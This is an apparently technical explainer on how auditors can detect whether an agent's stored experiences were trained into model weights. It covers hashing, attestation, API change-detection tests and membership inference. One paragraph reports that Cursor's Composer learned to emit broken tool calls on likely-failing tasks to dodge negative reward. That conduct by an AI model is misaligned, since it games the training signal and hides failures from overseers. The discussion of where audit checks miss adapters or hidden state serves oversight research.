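# Detecting whether a model's weights have absorbed specific agent experiences

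## How agent experiences enter model weights, and what counts as absorption

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. At each step, the model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as input for the next step. What the model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its context, the text it is given as input at that moment. The context disappears when a session ends, so many agents also have a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the model from which the software retrieves earlier experiences. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as an external repository that works alongside frozen weights.

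A developer can also train the model on the stored experiences. Consolidation is training that moves the content or effect of those experiences into the weights, where it persists even if someone deletes the store. An auditor will find it hard to tell whether particular experiences have been consolidated. A database record has an address and a date, but according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an experience in the weights is spread over many parameters, which makes it much harder to trace to its source or delete.

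Suppose a coding agent maintains payroll software for a client, and the monthly export fails. The agent reads the error message, tries two repairs that don't work, and then finds that the receiving system accepts the file only if the employee-number field has 11 characters, with leading zeros for shorter numbers. It changes the script to pad the field, the export succeeds, and the agent saves a one-line note about the 11-character requirement. The transcript and the note are both agent experience. Such records mix different kinds of information. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues) examines a similar repair and identifies incidental metadata, edits that matter only to one repository, and a method of diagnosis that would help elsewhere.

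In the next session, the software retrieves the note and the agent pads the field on the first attempt, though its weights have not changed. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) examines agents like this, built on a small model that never changes while another model rewrites its notes. Better performance from one week to the next is therefore not evidence of training while the agent still has access to the notes.

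Developers still have reasons to consolidate experiences into the weights. Retrieved notes take up context every time they are used, and a frozen model cannot adapt to deeper changes in its work. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for infrequent updates that distill long-term memory into the core model, aiming for generalization rather than pure memorization. If consolidation works as they intend, the traces an auditor looks for may not resemble the original record.

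### Four routes into the weights

The most direct route is supervised fine-tuning on the transcript. The developer feeds the recorded session to the model and adjusts the weights to make each recorded token (a word or a fragment of one) more probable given the tokens before it. Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of those tokens. Developers can leave some tokens out of the average. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss only to the agent's own words and tool calls, and uses user messages and tool results only as context. Training this way on the payroll session would make the padding edit more probable but would not train the model to predict the error message.

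SkillCore also changes the record before training. It aims to put skills, reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads when needed, into the weights. An AI model edits each session to remove the skill's text but keep the actions that followed it. Liu and colleagues do this only for procedures that carry over to other tasks, and they mix in a smaller share of sessions with task-specific skills intact. The payroll note is probably too specific to be removed this way. With a more general skill, such as how to debug a rejected export, only the actions would remain in the record.

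Liu and colleagues began with 3,352,057 sessions from real use, of which only 3.2% included a successful skill load followed by further actions. They annotated 44,960 of these and edited sessions to remove the skill text, and 10,037 edited sessions passed their checks. On 348 tasks without the skill text, an AI judge preferred a Qwen3-8B model trained only on the edited sessions to the original model in 82.8% of comparisons, and the rate of attempts to load a skill fell from 16.7% to 2.6%. A control model, trained on the same sessions with the skill text left in, won 58.9% of its comparisons and had a 44.5% rate of attempts to load a skill. Each model was trained only once. The tests replayed recorded tool results, so they measure how well a model continues a session, not whether it completes the task.

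Reinforcement learning doesn't need a text to imitate. The model attempts the task, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. For the payroll export, the reward might be 1 when the file goes through and 0 when it fails. Attempts that happen to pad the field to 11 characters score higher, so training makes padding more probable even though the reward doesn't specify a length.

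The commercial coding tool Cursor uses this route to train its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor turns users' responses to the model into rewards. Each cycle takes in billions of tokens of user interaction, adjusts all the weights and produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, as often as every five hours. The training had a side effect. The developers at first discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. A habit like this comes from rewards across many sessions, so a search for a single transcript that caused it would probably find nothing.

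An auditor may not know which training method a developer used. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train its models on interaction data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. GitHub listed the data in some detail, including file names and navigation patterns, but did not name a training method.

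On-policy distillation uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy has the memory in its context and the student copy does not. The student writes a response, and training moves its weights toward the probabilities that the teacher assigns at each token of that same response. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied this to knowledge that models had extracted from their own past solutions. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, then built it into a loop for deployed agents, in which a model extracts lessons from users' sessions and the developer trains on them with the loss

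$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,e,y}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(S_i\,\|\,T_i)\right].$$

Here *x* is a session up to the next response, *e* is an extracted lesson, *y* is the student's response, and *n* is the length of *y* in tokens. The loss is averaged over many such cases. S_i is the student's probability distribution for the *i*-th token of *y*, given *x* and the preceding tokens of *y*. T_i is the teacher's distribution for the same token, given the same context plus *e*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the payroll case, *e* is the note, and the loss is high where the student writes an unpadded field and the teacher would have padded it. The note is never a training target, so the loss does not directly reward reciting it.

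How well this route works depends on the setting. Dong and colleagues found gains over successive rounds in two text-based grid games. On two text adventures, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, recovered only 9.1% and 0.4% of the benefit of having the experience in context when the student wrote the training responses, but 96.7% and 98.4% when the teacher wrote them. They suspect that a student without the memory rarely produces good decisions, so the teacher has few to reinforce.

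An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model to hold new learning while the original weights stay unchanged. Developers can combine adapters with any of these training methods. *PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each of three skill categories in the video game Minecraft (crafting, gathering and combat). A larger model explores the game, and its verified successes are saved in an external store, along with pairs of a failed attempt and a later success at the same task. The rejected and the accepted payroll export would make such a pair. The adapters are trained to imitate the successes, and a second loss term raises the probability of each corrected attempt relative to the failed one. A scoring rule selects the skills worth consolidating, and training starts automatically when a skill's recent failure rate rises well above its past rate.

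PEAM completed 23 of 33 trials, compared with 18 for Voyager, an agent that retrieves skills from a library. That gap is uncertain with so few trials. The reduction in context is much clearer, from 31,200 tokens per task to about 4,600. Each adapter has about 83 million parameters, separate from the model's 8 billion, so an auditor who compared only the original weights would find no change.

### Text, lesson and skill

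"The weights have absorbed the payroll session" can mean several things. The model may have absorbed the text, so that it gives the recorded words a higher probability than it otherwise would. Verbatim reproduction is the extreme case, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats it separately from whether the model's loss on a text carries any trace of training. The model may instead have absorbed the lesson, so that when asked what the export requires, it answers "11 characters", however it words the answer. Or it may have absorbed the skill, so that it writes the padding when working on the client's code, whether or not it can state the rule.

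Experiments by Gou and colleagues show that a model can be trained on transcripts of its experience and gain little ability from them. They let a model make repeated attempts at 749 software-engineering tasks. It succeeded in 5.3% of attempts without that experience and 76.4% with the experience in context. They then trained the model on the experience in two ways and tested it without the experience in context. Fine-tuning on the transcripts raised success to 8.0%, which is 3.8% of the gain from having the experience in context. Distillation from a teacher that had the experience in context raised it to 51.4%, or 64.8% of that gain. On six text adventures, fine-tuning on transcripts left the model slightly worse than before. An auditor who tested only what the fine-tuned model could do would have found almost no sign of the experience, even though the model was trained directly on the transcripts.

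*From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch in reinforcement learning on problems whose reward did not depend on the reference solution. Training changed the model's behavior on the problems it had seen, but tests based on the probability the model assigns to the text became no better at identifying those problems.

Skills are also poor evidence of their source, because training on some tasks can improve performance on others. Gou and colleagues' distilled model improved from 4.62% to 8.84% on 494 tasks that its experience did not include. SkillCore's 8-billion-parameter model won 82.2% of comparisons involving skills absent from its final training set. A model that handles the payroll export well may have learned from this client's session, from another client with the same receiving system, or from a public manual.

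### What a rule might forbid

The simplest rule forbids any change to the weights while the agent is in use. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the weights before and after use. Even one changed value is a breach, and the auditor doesn't need to know which experience caused it. The rule must define "weights", because PEAM would comply if the term covered only the original model, but not if it also covered adapters.

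A rule against training on agent memories lets the developer update the weights, but not with those memories. A change in the weights is therefore little evidence of a violation, since the developer may have trained on licensed code or on exercises written for the purpose. The auditor needs evidence that the training used agent experience. The auditor doesn't have to identify which sessions were used, so weak signals from thousands of sessions can add up to strong evidence. Proving compliance is harder, because the developer must show that none of the stored sessions were used. The rule's drafters must also decide whether training on a lesson extracted from a session, or on a reward computed from it, counts as training on the memory.

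A narrower rule bars training only on specified memories, such as everything from the payroll client. GitHub already has a policy of this kind. It does not train on interaction data from its Business and Enterprise plans, from enterprise-owned repositories or from users who opt out, but it may train on other users' data. Proof that Copilot's models had learned from user sessions would therefore not establish a violation. An auditor would have to show that the models had learned from excluded sessions, and rule out permitted sessions with similar content as the explanation. But the auditor knows exactly which records to test, and the client may have copies of them.

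### Members, reference models and error rates

A member is a record that the developer used in training, and a non-member is a comparable record that the developer did not use. Membership inference is a statistical test for telling the two apart. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so many tests compare the audited model with a reference model trained without the record. The reference model indicates how the record would have scored if the developer had not used it.

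The invented figures below show the calculation for eight sessions. Log-probabilities are averages per token, and values nearer zero mean the model assigned the text a higher probability. The score is the audited model's value minus the reference model's.

| Session | Status | Audited model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (payroll export) | member | −1.10 | −1.90 | 0.80 |
| B | member | −2.00 | −2.50 | 0.50 |
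| C | member | −0.90 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| D | member | −1.60 | −1.70 | 0.10 |
| E | non-member | −1.50 | −1.90 | 0.40 |
| F | non-member | −0.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| G | non-member | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0.00 |
| H | non-member | −1.30 | −1.20 | −0.10 |

If the auditor flags every score above 0.25, the test catches A, B and C but wrongly flags E. Its true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, is 75%, and its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.45 removes the false alarm but misses C, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0%. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. The member scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.81. If the auditor uses only the audited model's figures, the member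 scores higher in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

Real tests can depend just as heavily on the reference model. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies membership inference against on-policy distillation. In one of its comparisons, scores that didn't use suitably trained reference models had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61, while the best existing method that did use them had an average AUC of 0.826.

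For a rule with penalties, the false-positive rate matters more than the AUC. Suppose training had used exactly the 10,037 edited sessions among the 3,352,057 in SkillCore's collection. A test with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, run over the whole collection, would flag about 5,000 sessions correctly and 33,000 wrongly, so only 13% of the flagged sessions would have been used in training.

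### What the auditor can see

An auditor with access to text alone can ask the model about the export format, or give it the payroll script and see whether it pads the field. Scores like those in the table require token probabilities. With the weights of two checkpoints, from before and after the suspected training, the auditor can directly compare the weights and the internal activity they produce. With training records, the auditor can look for the session itself.

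Papers define the usual labels for these access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log-probabilities as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, memory store and tool traces, but not the weights. The payroll client's software contractor could be in that position, with access to the suspect session but no way to score it. *AI Forensics* includes training data in white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data and logs in a separate "outside-the-box" category. An agreement that promises an auditor white-box access may therefore or may not include training data and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes outside access to model internals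 and training data as highly limited in practice, with the developer deciding how much to grant.

Even complete training data may not contain the session in recognizable form. SkillCore's editing would remove the skill text, the extraction step of Dong and colleagues might reduce the session to one sentence among many, and under reinforcement learning the records of the payroll episode might contain little more than a reward. The auditor then needs a log that links each training item to the session it came from. Guo and colleagues recommend clearly logging which experiences went into the parameters, because agents that store experience there may be harder to inspect than agents with external memories.

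## Checking whether the weights changed at all

To enforce a ban on any change to the weights in use, an auditor only has to check whether the model serving the payroll client in June is identical to the one the developer registered in January. An auditor with access to the weight files can do this with a standard computer security tool. An outsider may have only an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, and must then rely on the model's outputs.

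### Hashing the weight files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Before deployment, the auditor runs a function such as SHA-256 over the agent's weight files and saves the 256-bit digests. Later, the auditor runs the same function over the current files and compares the new digests with the saved ones.

Large models span many files, so it helps to keep the digests in one list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists a digest for every file in a bundle, which can include configuration and tokenizer files as well as weights. A digital signature over the whole list lets anyone check who published it and whether it has been altered since. Sigstore's *model_signing* library can also hash a large file in pieces, so a mismatch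 shows roughly where the file changed. Signatures may need replacing over time. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

SHA-256 mixes each 512-bit block of the file into a running 256-bit state, which it then uses to process the next block, so a change to even one bit carries through to the final digest. For example, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes the weight to 0.50390625 and would change about half the bits of the digest. NIST, the US standards agency, considers it computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same digest. A developer therefore can't train the model and then adjust a few unimportant weights to restore the old digest.

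A mismatch between digests doesn't show how large the change was or whether training caused it. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, changes the digest even though the model has learned nothing. Sharif's draft internet specification provides a separate signed record for quantized copies. Without such a record, an auditor could mistake routine quantization for a breach.

### Checking the copy that serves users

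Matching digests prove only that the files the developer handed over have not changed. The developer could keep those files in an archive and serve the payroll client from another copy.

Remote attestation can close much of this gap. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operating system. The hardware hashes the software it loads. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns a report containing the hash and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware design and on trust in its vendor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that whoever runs the machines must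 protect them against physical attack, which is a problem if the developer under audit owns the data center. The slowdown is a smaller obstacle, since the same survey puts it at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters.

NVIDIA's current GPUs support attestation, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the signed measurement as covering the software loaded at launch. The auditor also needs a measurement of the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes software that provides one by hashing the base model and its adapter together at startup. The software attaches this digest to every later response but computes it only once, so the digest would not reflect a change made in memory after startup.

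*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need trusted hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, number formats and hidden prompts. For each response, the developer then proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment, within rounding error. At the default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of its computation doesn't match. A small update might also pass if its effects stay within the rounding tolerance. Proving is also slow. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

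### Learned state outside the main weights

A developer can leave the main weights alone and put what the agent has learned somewhere else. PEAM's adapters are one example.

Trained prompt tokens are much smaller. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and a developer can train extra vectors that correspond to no actual words. *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places 20 of these before the agent's input. In the paper's largest setting, a teacher copy of the model sees 20 past sessions, while a student copy sees 8 sessions and the trained vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until the student reproduces the teacher's actions, so the vectors have to make up for the 12 missing sessions. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers each, the 20 vectors contain 81,920 trained numbers, or about one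 for every 100,000 weights.

The trained vectors added little to the agent's performance. With Llama, adding them to the system's written lessons changed average success from 65.2% to 65.1% on database tasks and from 49.5% to 50.1% on operating-system tasks. They were more useful for saving memory. With 32 past sessions, the smaller Qwen model ran out of memory unless it used the vectors. An auditor enforcing a ban on learned state would still have to look for them, because the ban applies whether or not the learning helped.

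Caches are a less obvious case. As a model reads, it stores intermediate values for each token to avoid recomputing them. If the software saves those values and loads them next week, the model continues as though it had just read the payroll transcript. No training has taken place, and deleting the cache removes the effect, so a saved cache is closer to a memory store than to consolidation. A rule for separating the two should state how it classifies saved caches.

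Some models also have layers whose parameters update as the model processes input. The file on disk holds the starting values, and the updated values exist only in the server's memory until the software resets or saves them.

| Where the learned state sits | Does a hash of the main weight files reveal it? | What the rule must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | No, unless the developer merges it into the main weights | Every adapter the server can load |
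| Trained prompt tokens | No | Vectors added to the input |
| Saved cache | No | Caches kept between sessions |
| Layers that update during use | Only if the developer saves the new values to those files | Values in memory, or a reset after each session |

Even with these items on the list of digests, the server may be able to load a file that isn't listed, so the rule should also forbid the serving software from loading any learned state that the developer has not registered. If state changes during a session, the auditor needs to measure it again at the end or have evidence that the software discarded it. Song's design partly meets this need because its proofs record cached values and recurrent state along with the rest of the computation.

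### Testing through an API

The payroll client probably can't hash anything. It can send the same requests on two dates and compare the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, state this as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \theta_0=\theta_1,$$

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the model's parameters on the first and second dates. The auditor rejects it if an unchanged model would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. Some variation is normal, because a server processes requests in changing batches and on different GPUs, which alters the rounding.

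The client must send these requests to the model with the agent's memory store disconnected, since a newly retrieved note would also change the answers. If the developer loads a separate adapter for each client, requests from another account would not use the payroll client's adapter.

Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, introduced, uses about the shortest request possible. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities that the API returns for the likeliest tokens. After 10 requests on each date, the auditor averages each token's values and computes

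$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where *m* is the number of different tokens seen and the two terms are token *i*'s average log-probability on each date. To take an invented case with three tokens, suppose the averages move from −0.50 to −0.52, from −1.60 to −1.55 and from −2.90 to −2.98. The differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, so *S* is 0.05. To judge whether that is large, the auditor pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of 10 and recomputes *S*, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one.

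Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find out how small a change such tests can detect. It makes 58 altered variants of a model. Some are fine-tuned, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, a common kind of adapter. Both methods use between 1 and 512 training steps, with one conversation per step. The conversations are ordinary exchanges between users and GPT-4, which makes the changes realistic and hard to spot. The remaining variants have some weights set to zero or have random noise added to the weights.

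On five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, log-probability tracking had an overall AUC of 0.915. It detected a single step of full fine-tuning, so training once on one conversation can leave a measurable trace in the answer to the prompt "x". Each test used 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens. At GPT-4.1 prices, sending one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year. A comparison of scores on 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 but needed about 210,000 input tokens per test.

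LoRA variants were much harder to detect. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness if developers keep agent experience in adapters. Access is another weakness, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities.

The newer method, B3IT, needs only the model's text output. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its top token, but on a border input it sometimes gives one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one token dominates. During setup, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each, keeps those that give more than one answer, and samples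 each of these 50 times as a reference. To test the model later, the auditor sends five of these prompts three times each.

Using several prompts matters because three answers to one prompt are little evidence. If two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is less than one in a thousand. On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 for one step of full fine-tuning. Running the 15-request test every hour would cost about $2.20 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, so B3IT can be used on far more endpoints than log-probability tracking, though it is modestly less sensitive.

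Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare the API with a trusted local copy of the model instead of with its own past. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each and generates 100 local responses to each prompt. The local copy scores every response by how far down its own ranking the chosen tokens were. The auditor then finds where the API's response falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction *r* between 0 and 1. If the models are identical, the values of *r* spread evenly over that range. The test measures the departure from an even spread as

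$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n},$$

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a provider would find it harder to recognize the audit and treat it differently.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Smallest fine-tuning change reported | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the API | One full step on one conversation | 20, with one output token each |
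| B3IT | Text from the API and border inputs | One full step on one conversation, with an AUC of 0.87 | 15, after a setup stage |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the API and a trusted local copy | LoRA training on 500 examples, within the first pass | 100, plus 10,000 local responses |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Zhu and colleagues did not use TinyChange, and they trained their adapters at a learning rate 100 times as high, so each step moved the weights further. Their result suggests that adapters trained at more usual rates are easier to detect than the TinyChange figures imply. But the test mostly missed 8-bit quantization, and a client can't run it if the developer keeps the weights secret.

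### Changes with other causes

All three API tests detect changes in the outputs, which can have causes other than new weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outside test could have detected that change even though nobody had retrained the model. They used log-probabilities to track 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but could not establish the causes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. With B3IT, they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model.

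Making a test more tolerant of ordinary changes also makes it less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated an adapted version of the rank-based test so that it would not flag legitimate differences in temperature, repetition penalties or default prompts. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test could no longer detect a provider that answered 10% of them with another model.

A hash avoids these false alarms because it doesn't depend on outputs, but it isn't useful once the rule allows some training. For a model updated as often as Cursor's Composer, the hash would keep changing whether or not the training data included the payroll client's sessions. To find out whether it did, an auditor would have to examine what changed between the checkpoints, test the model for signs of the sessions, or obtain the training records.

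## Membership inference when transcripts were learned as text

Suppose the payroll client has kept a copy of the session and suspects that the developer fine-tuned the model on it. Membership inference tests this by running the transcript through the model and measuring the probability it assigns to each token. The auditor needs the exact text and access to the token probabilities. As with the API tests, the auditor must also disconnect the memory store. *MRMMIA* (2026) describes membership tests that target a chat agent's memory, and an auditor who left the store connected could accidentally test the memory instead of the weights. The tests below suit transcripts that the model learned to imitate as text, but sessions that shaped it only through rewards or distillation require other methods.

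### Why training lowers a transcript's loss

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss at position *t* is the negative log-probability of the recorded token *x*ₜ. Its gradient with respect to the logit *z*ᵥ of any token *v* is

$$\text{gradient}(z_v)=\begin{cases}p(v)-1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the recorded token}\\ p(v) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

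where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives *v* at that position. Training moves the logits against the gradient. It pushes the recorded token's logit up by an amount proportional to one minus its probability, and pushes the other logits down.

If the model already assigns a probability of 0.95 to a closing bracket in the payroll script, the upward push is only 0.05. If it assigns 0.10 to the "11" in the agent's repair, the push is 0.90. Training therefore changes the model most at the tokens to which it had assigned low probability.

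When a developer leaves tokens out of the loss, as SkillCore does with tool results, training doesn't directly raise their probability. An auditor who knows which tokens the loss included should score only those, which are usually the agent's own words and commands. An auditor who doesn't can score the agent's tokens and the tool results separately.

### From raw loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test uses the average log-probability of the transcript's *T* tokens,

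$$L_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

and flags the transcript if the average is above a threshold. But a session full of routine directory listings will score well whether or not the developer trained on it.

Some tests are meant to correct for this without a second model. The zlib test compares the loss with the size of the text after compression, since predictable text usually compresses well. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 published tests on OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developer publishes the training data. The best had an average AUC of 0.68. Zlib, one of the 18, averaged 0.67 on data from the last stages of training, which included real chat conversations.

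A reference model gives a better correction. The score is then

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x)=L_\theta(x)-L_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

which is how the earlier table of eight sessions produced its scores. The obvious reference for an updated agent is its earlier checkpoint. But the earlier checkpoint lacks everything the developer has trained on since, not just the payroll session. The ideal reference would be a model with identical training except for that session.

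A single reference also doesn't show how much the score would vary by chance. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates this by training many reference models, some with the record and some without. The auditor fits a normal curve to the losses in each group and computes

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(f_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(f_\theta(x))},$$

where *f* is the audited model's loss on the record and the two terms are the heights of the curves at that loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that models trained without the payroll session have an average loss of 1.90 on it, models trained with it have an average of 1.75, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.10. If the audited model's loss is 1.78, the ratio is about 2, which is weak evidence of training. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the same loss would give a ratio of about 1,800. An auditor who can't train models on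 the record can use an offline version, which only asks how unusual the loss would be for a model trained without it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well LiRA works on language models. With 128 reference models per test and one pass through a training set of the usual size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeated training increased the AUC more, from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the data for a model with 140 million parameters.

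Even the highest scores were not reliable enough to accuse a developer of training on a particular record. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. For many texts that were in the training data, the test's chance of identifying them was close to 50%, so training on the same data in a different order could change the result.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model could reproduce the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest one to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So if the model can't reproduce the payroll transcript, that is little evidence that the developer left it out of training.

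### Tokens that a fine-tuned model still gets wrong

Those results come from models trained from scratch on huge datasets. Consolidation is more like fine-tuning, which uses far less data and often goes through it several times, so each record leaves a stronger trace. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduced a test for this setting called EZ-MIA. It uses the checkpoint from before fine-tuning as its reference, so the auditor doesn't have to train anything.

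EZ-MIA uses only error positions, where the later checkpoint's top prediction is not the recorded token. It skips the other positions because the gradient there is usually small, so members and non-members look much alike. At error positions, training on the record raises the recorded token's probability, though often not enough to make it the top prediction.

At each error position, the auditor subtracts the token's log-probability under the earlier checkpoint from its log-probability under the later one. Call this change δₜ and the set of error positions *E*. The score is the total upward movement divided by the total downward movement:

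$$\mathrm{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-\delta_t,0)}.$$

A short record with changes of 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 has an upward total of 0.9 and a downward total of 0.3, so its score is 3. A record with changes of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 scores 1, because training moved its tokens down as much as up.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens and held out another 10,000 from the same source to serve as non-members. They updated all the weights in some models and trained LoRA adapters for others.

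| Model and text | Training | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | All weights | 0.984 | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, news | All weights | 0.993 | 82.6% |
| GPT-2, news | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, news | All weights | 0.999 | 99.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, news | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% |
| Stable-Code-3B, Python code | LoRA | 0.893 | 38.8% |

On the encyclopedia articles, the best earlier method identified 17.5% of members. EZ-MIA also works after only a few passes over the training data. In a smaller test on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, it identified 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three.

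LoRA greatly weakened the evidence, as it did for the API tests that look for any change in a model. The code result is more encouraging for an auditor of coding agents. But short records need care, because in the smaller test the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The agent's one-line note about the 11-character field is even shorter, so an auditor should compare it with other short notes rather than full transcripts.

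Text shared across a dataset is another source of error. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 synthetic lessons and measured how far the loss fell on each token. It fell by an average of 0.393 for members and 0.331 for lessons the model had never seen, so most of the improvement came from learning the lessons' shared style and vocabulary. The largest drops were on terms common throughout the dataset, and they appeared about equally in both groups. Tool names, field names and prompt templates, which recur throughout agent logs, would probably behave the same way.

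A few such tokens can dominate a transcript's average. Chen and colleagues limit their influence by sliding a window of *w* tokens along the text and counting how often the later model has the lower loss:

$$T(w)=\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{earlier}}>\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{later}}\right].$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and ℓ is the loss on each one. A very large drop in loss on a template token can now affect only the few windows that contain it. The final score is an average over several window sizes. Across eleven datasets, this test had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best alternative. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2% for the best alternative.

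### A coin flip inside a real training run

To measure exactly how much one record changes a model, researchers need two training runs that differ only in whether they include that record. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this with OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They worked on its mid-training, a 50-billion-token stage after the main pretraining.

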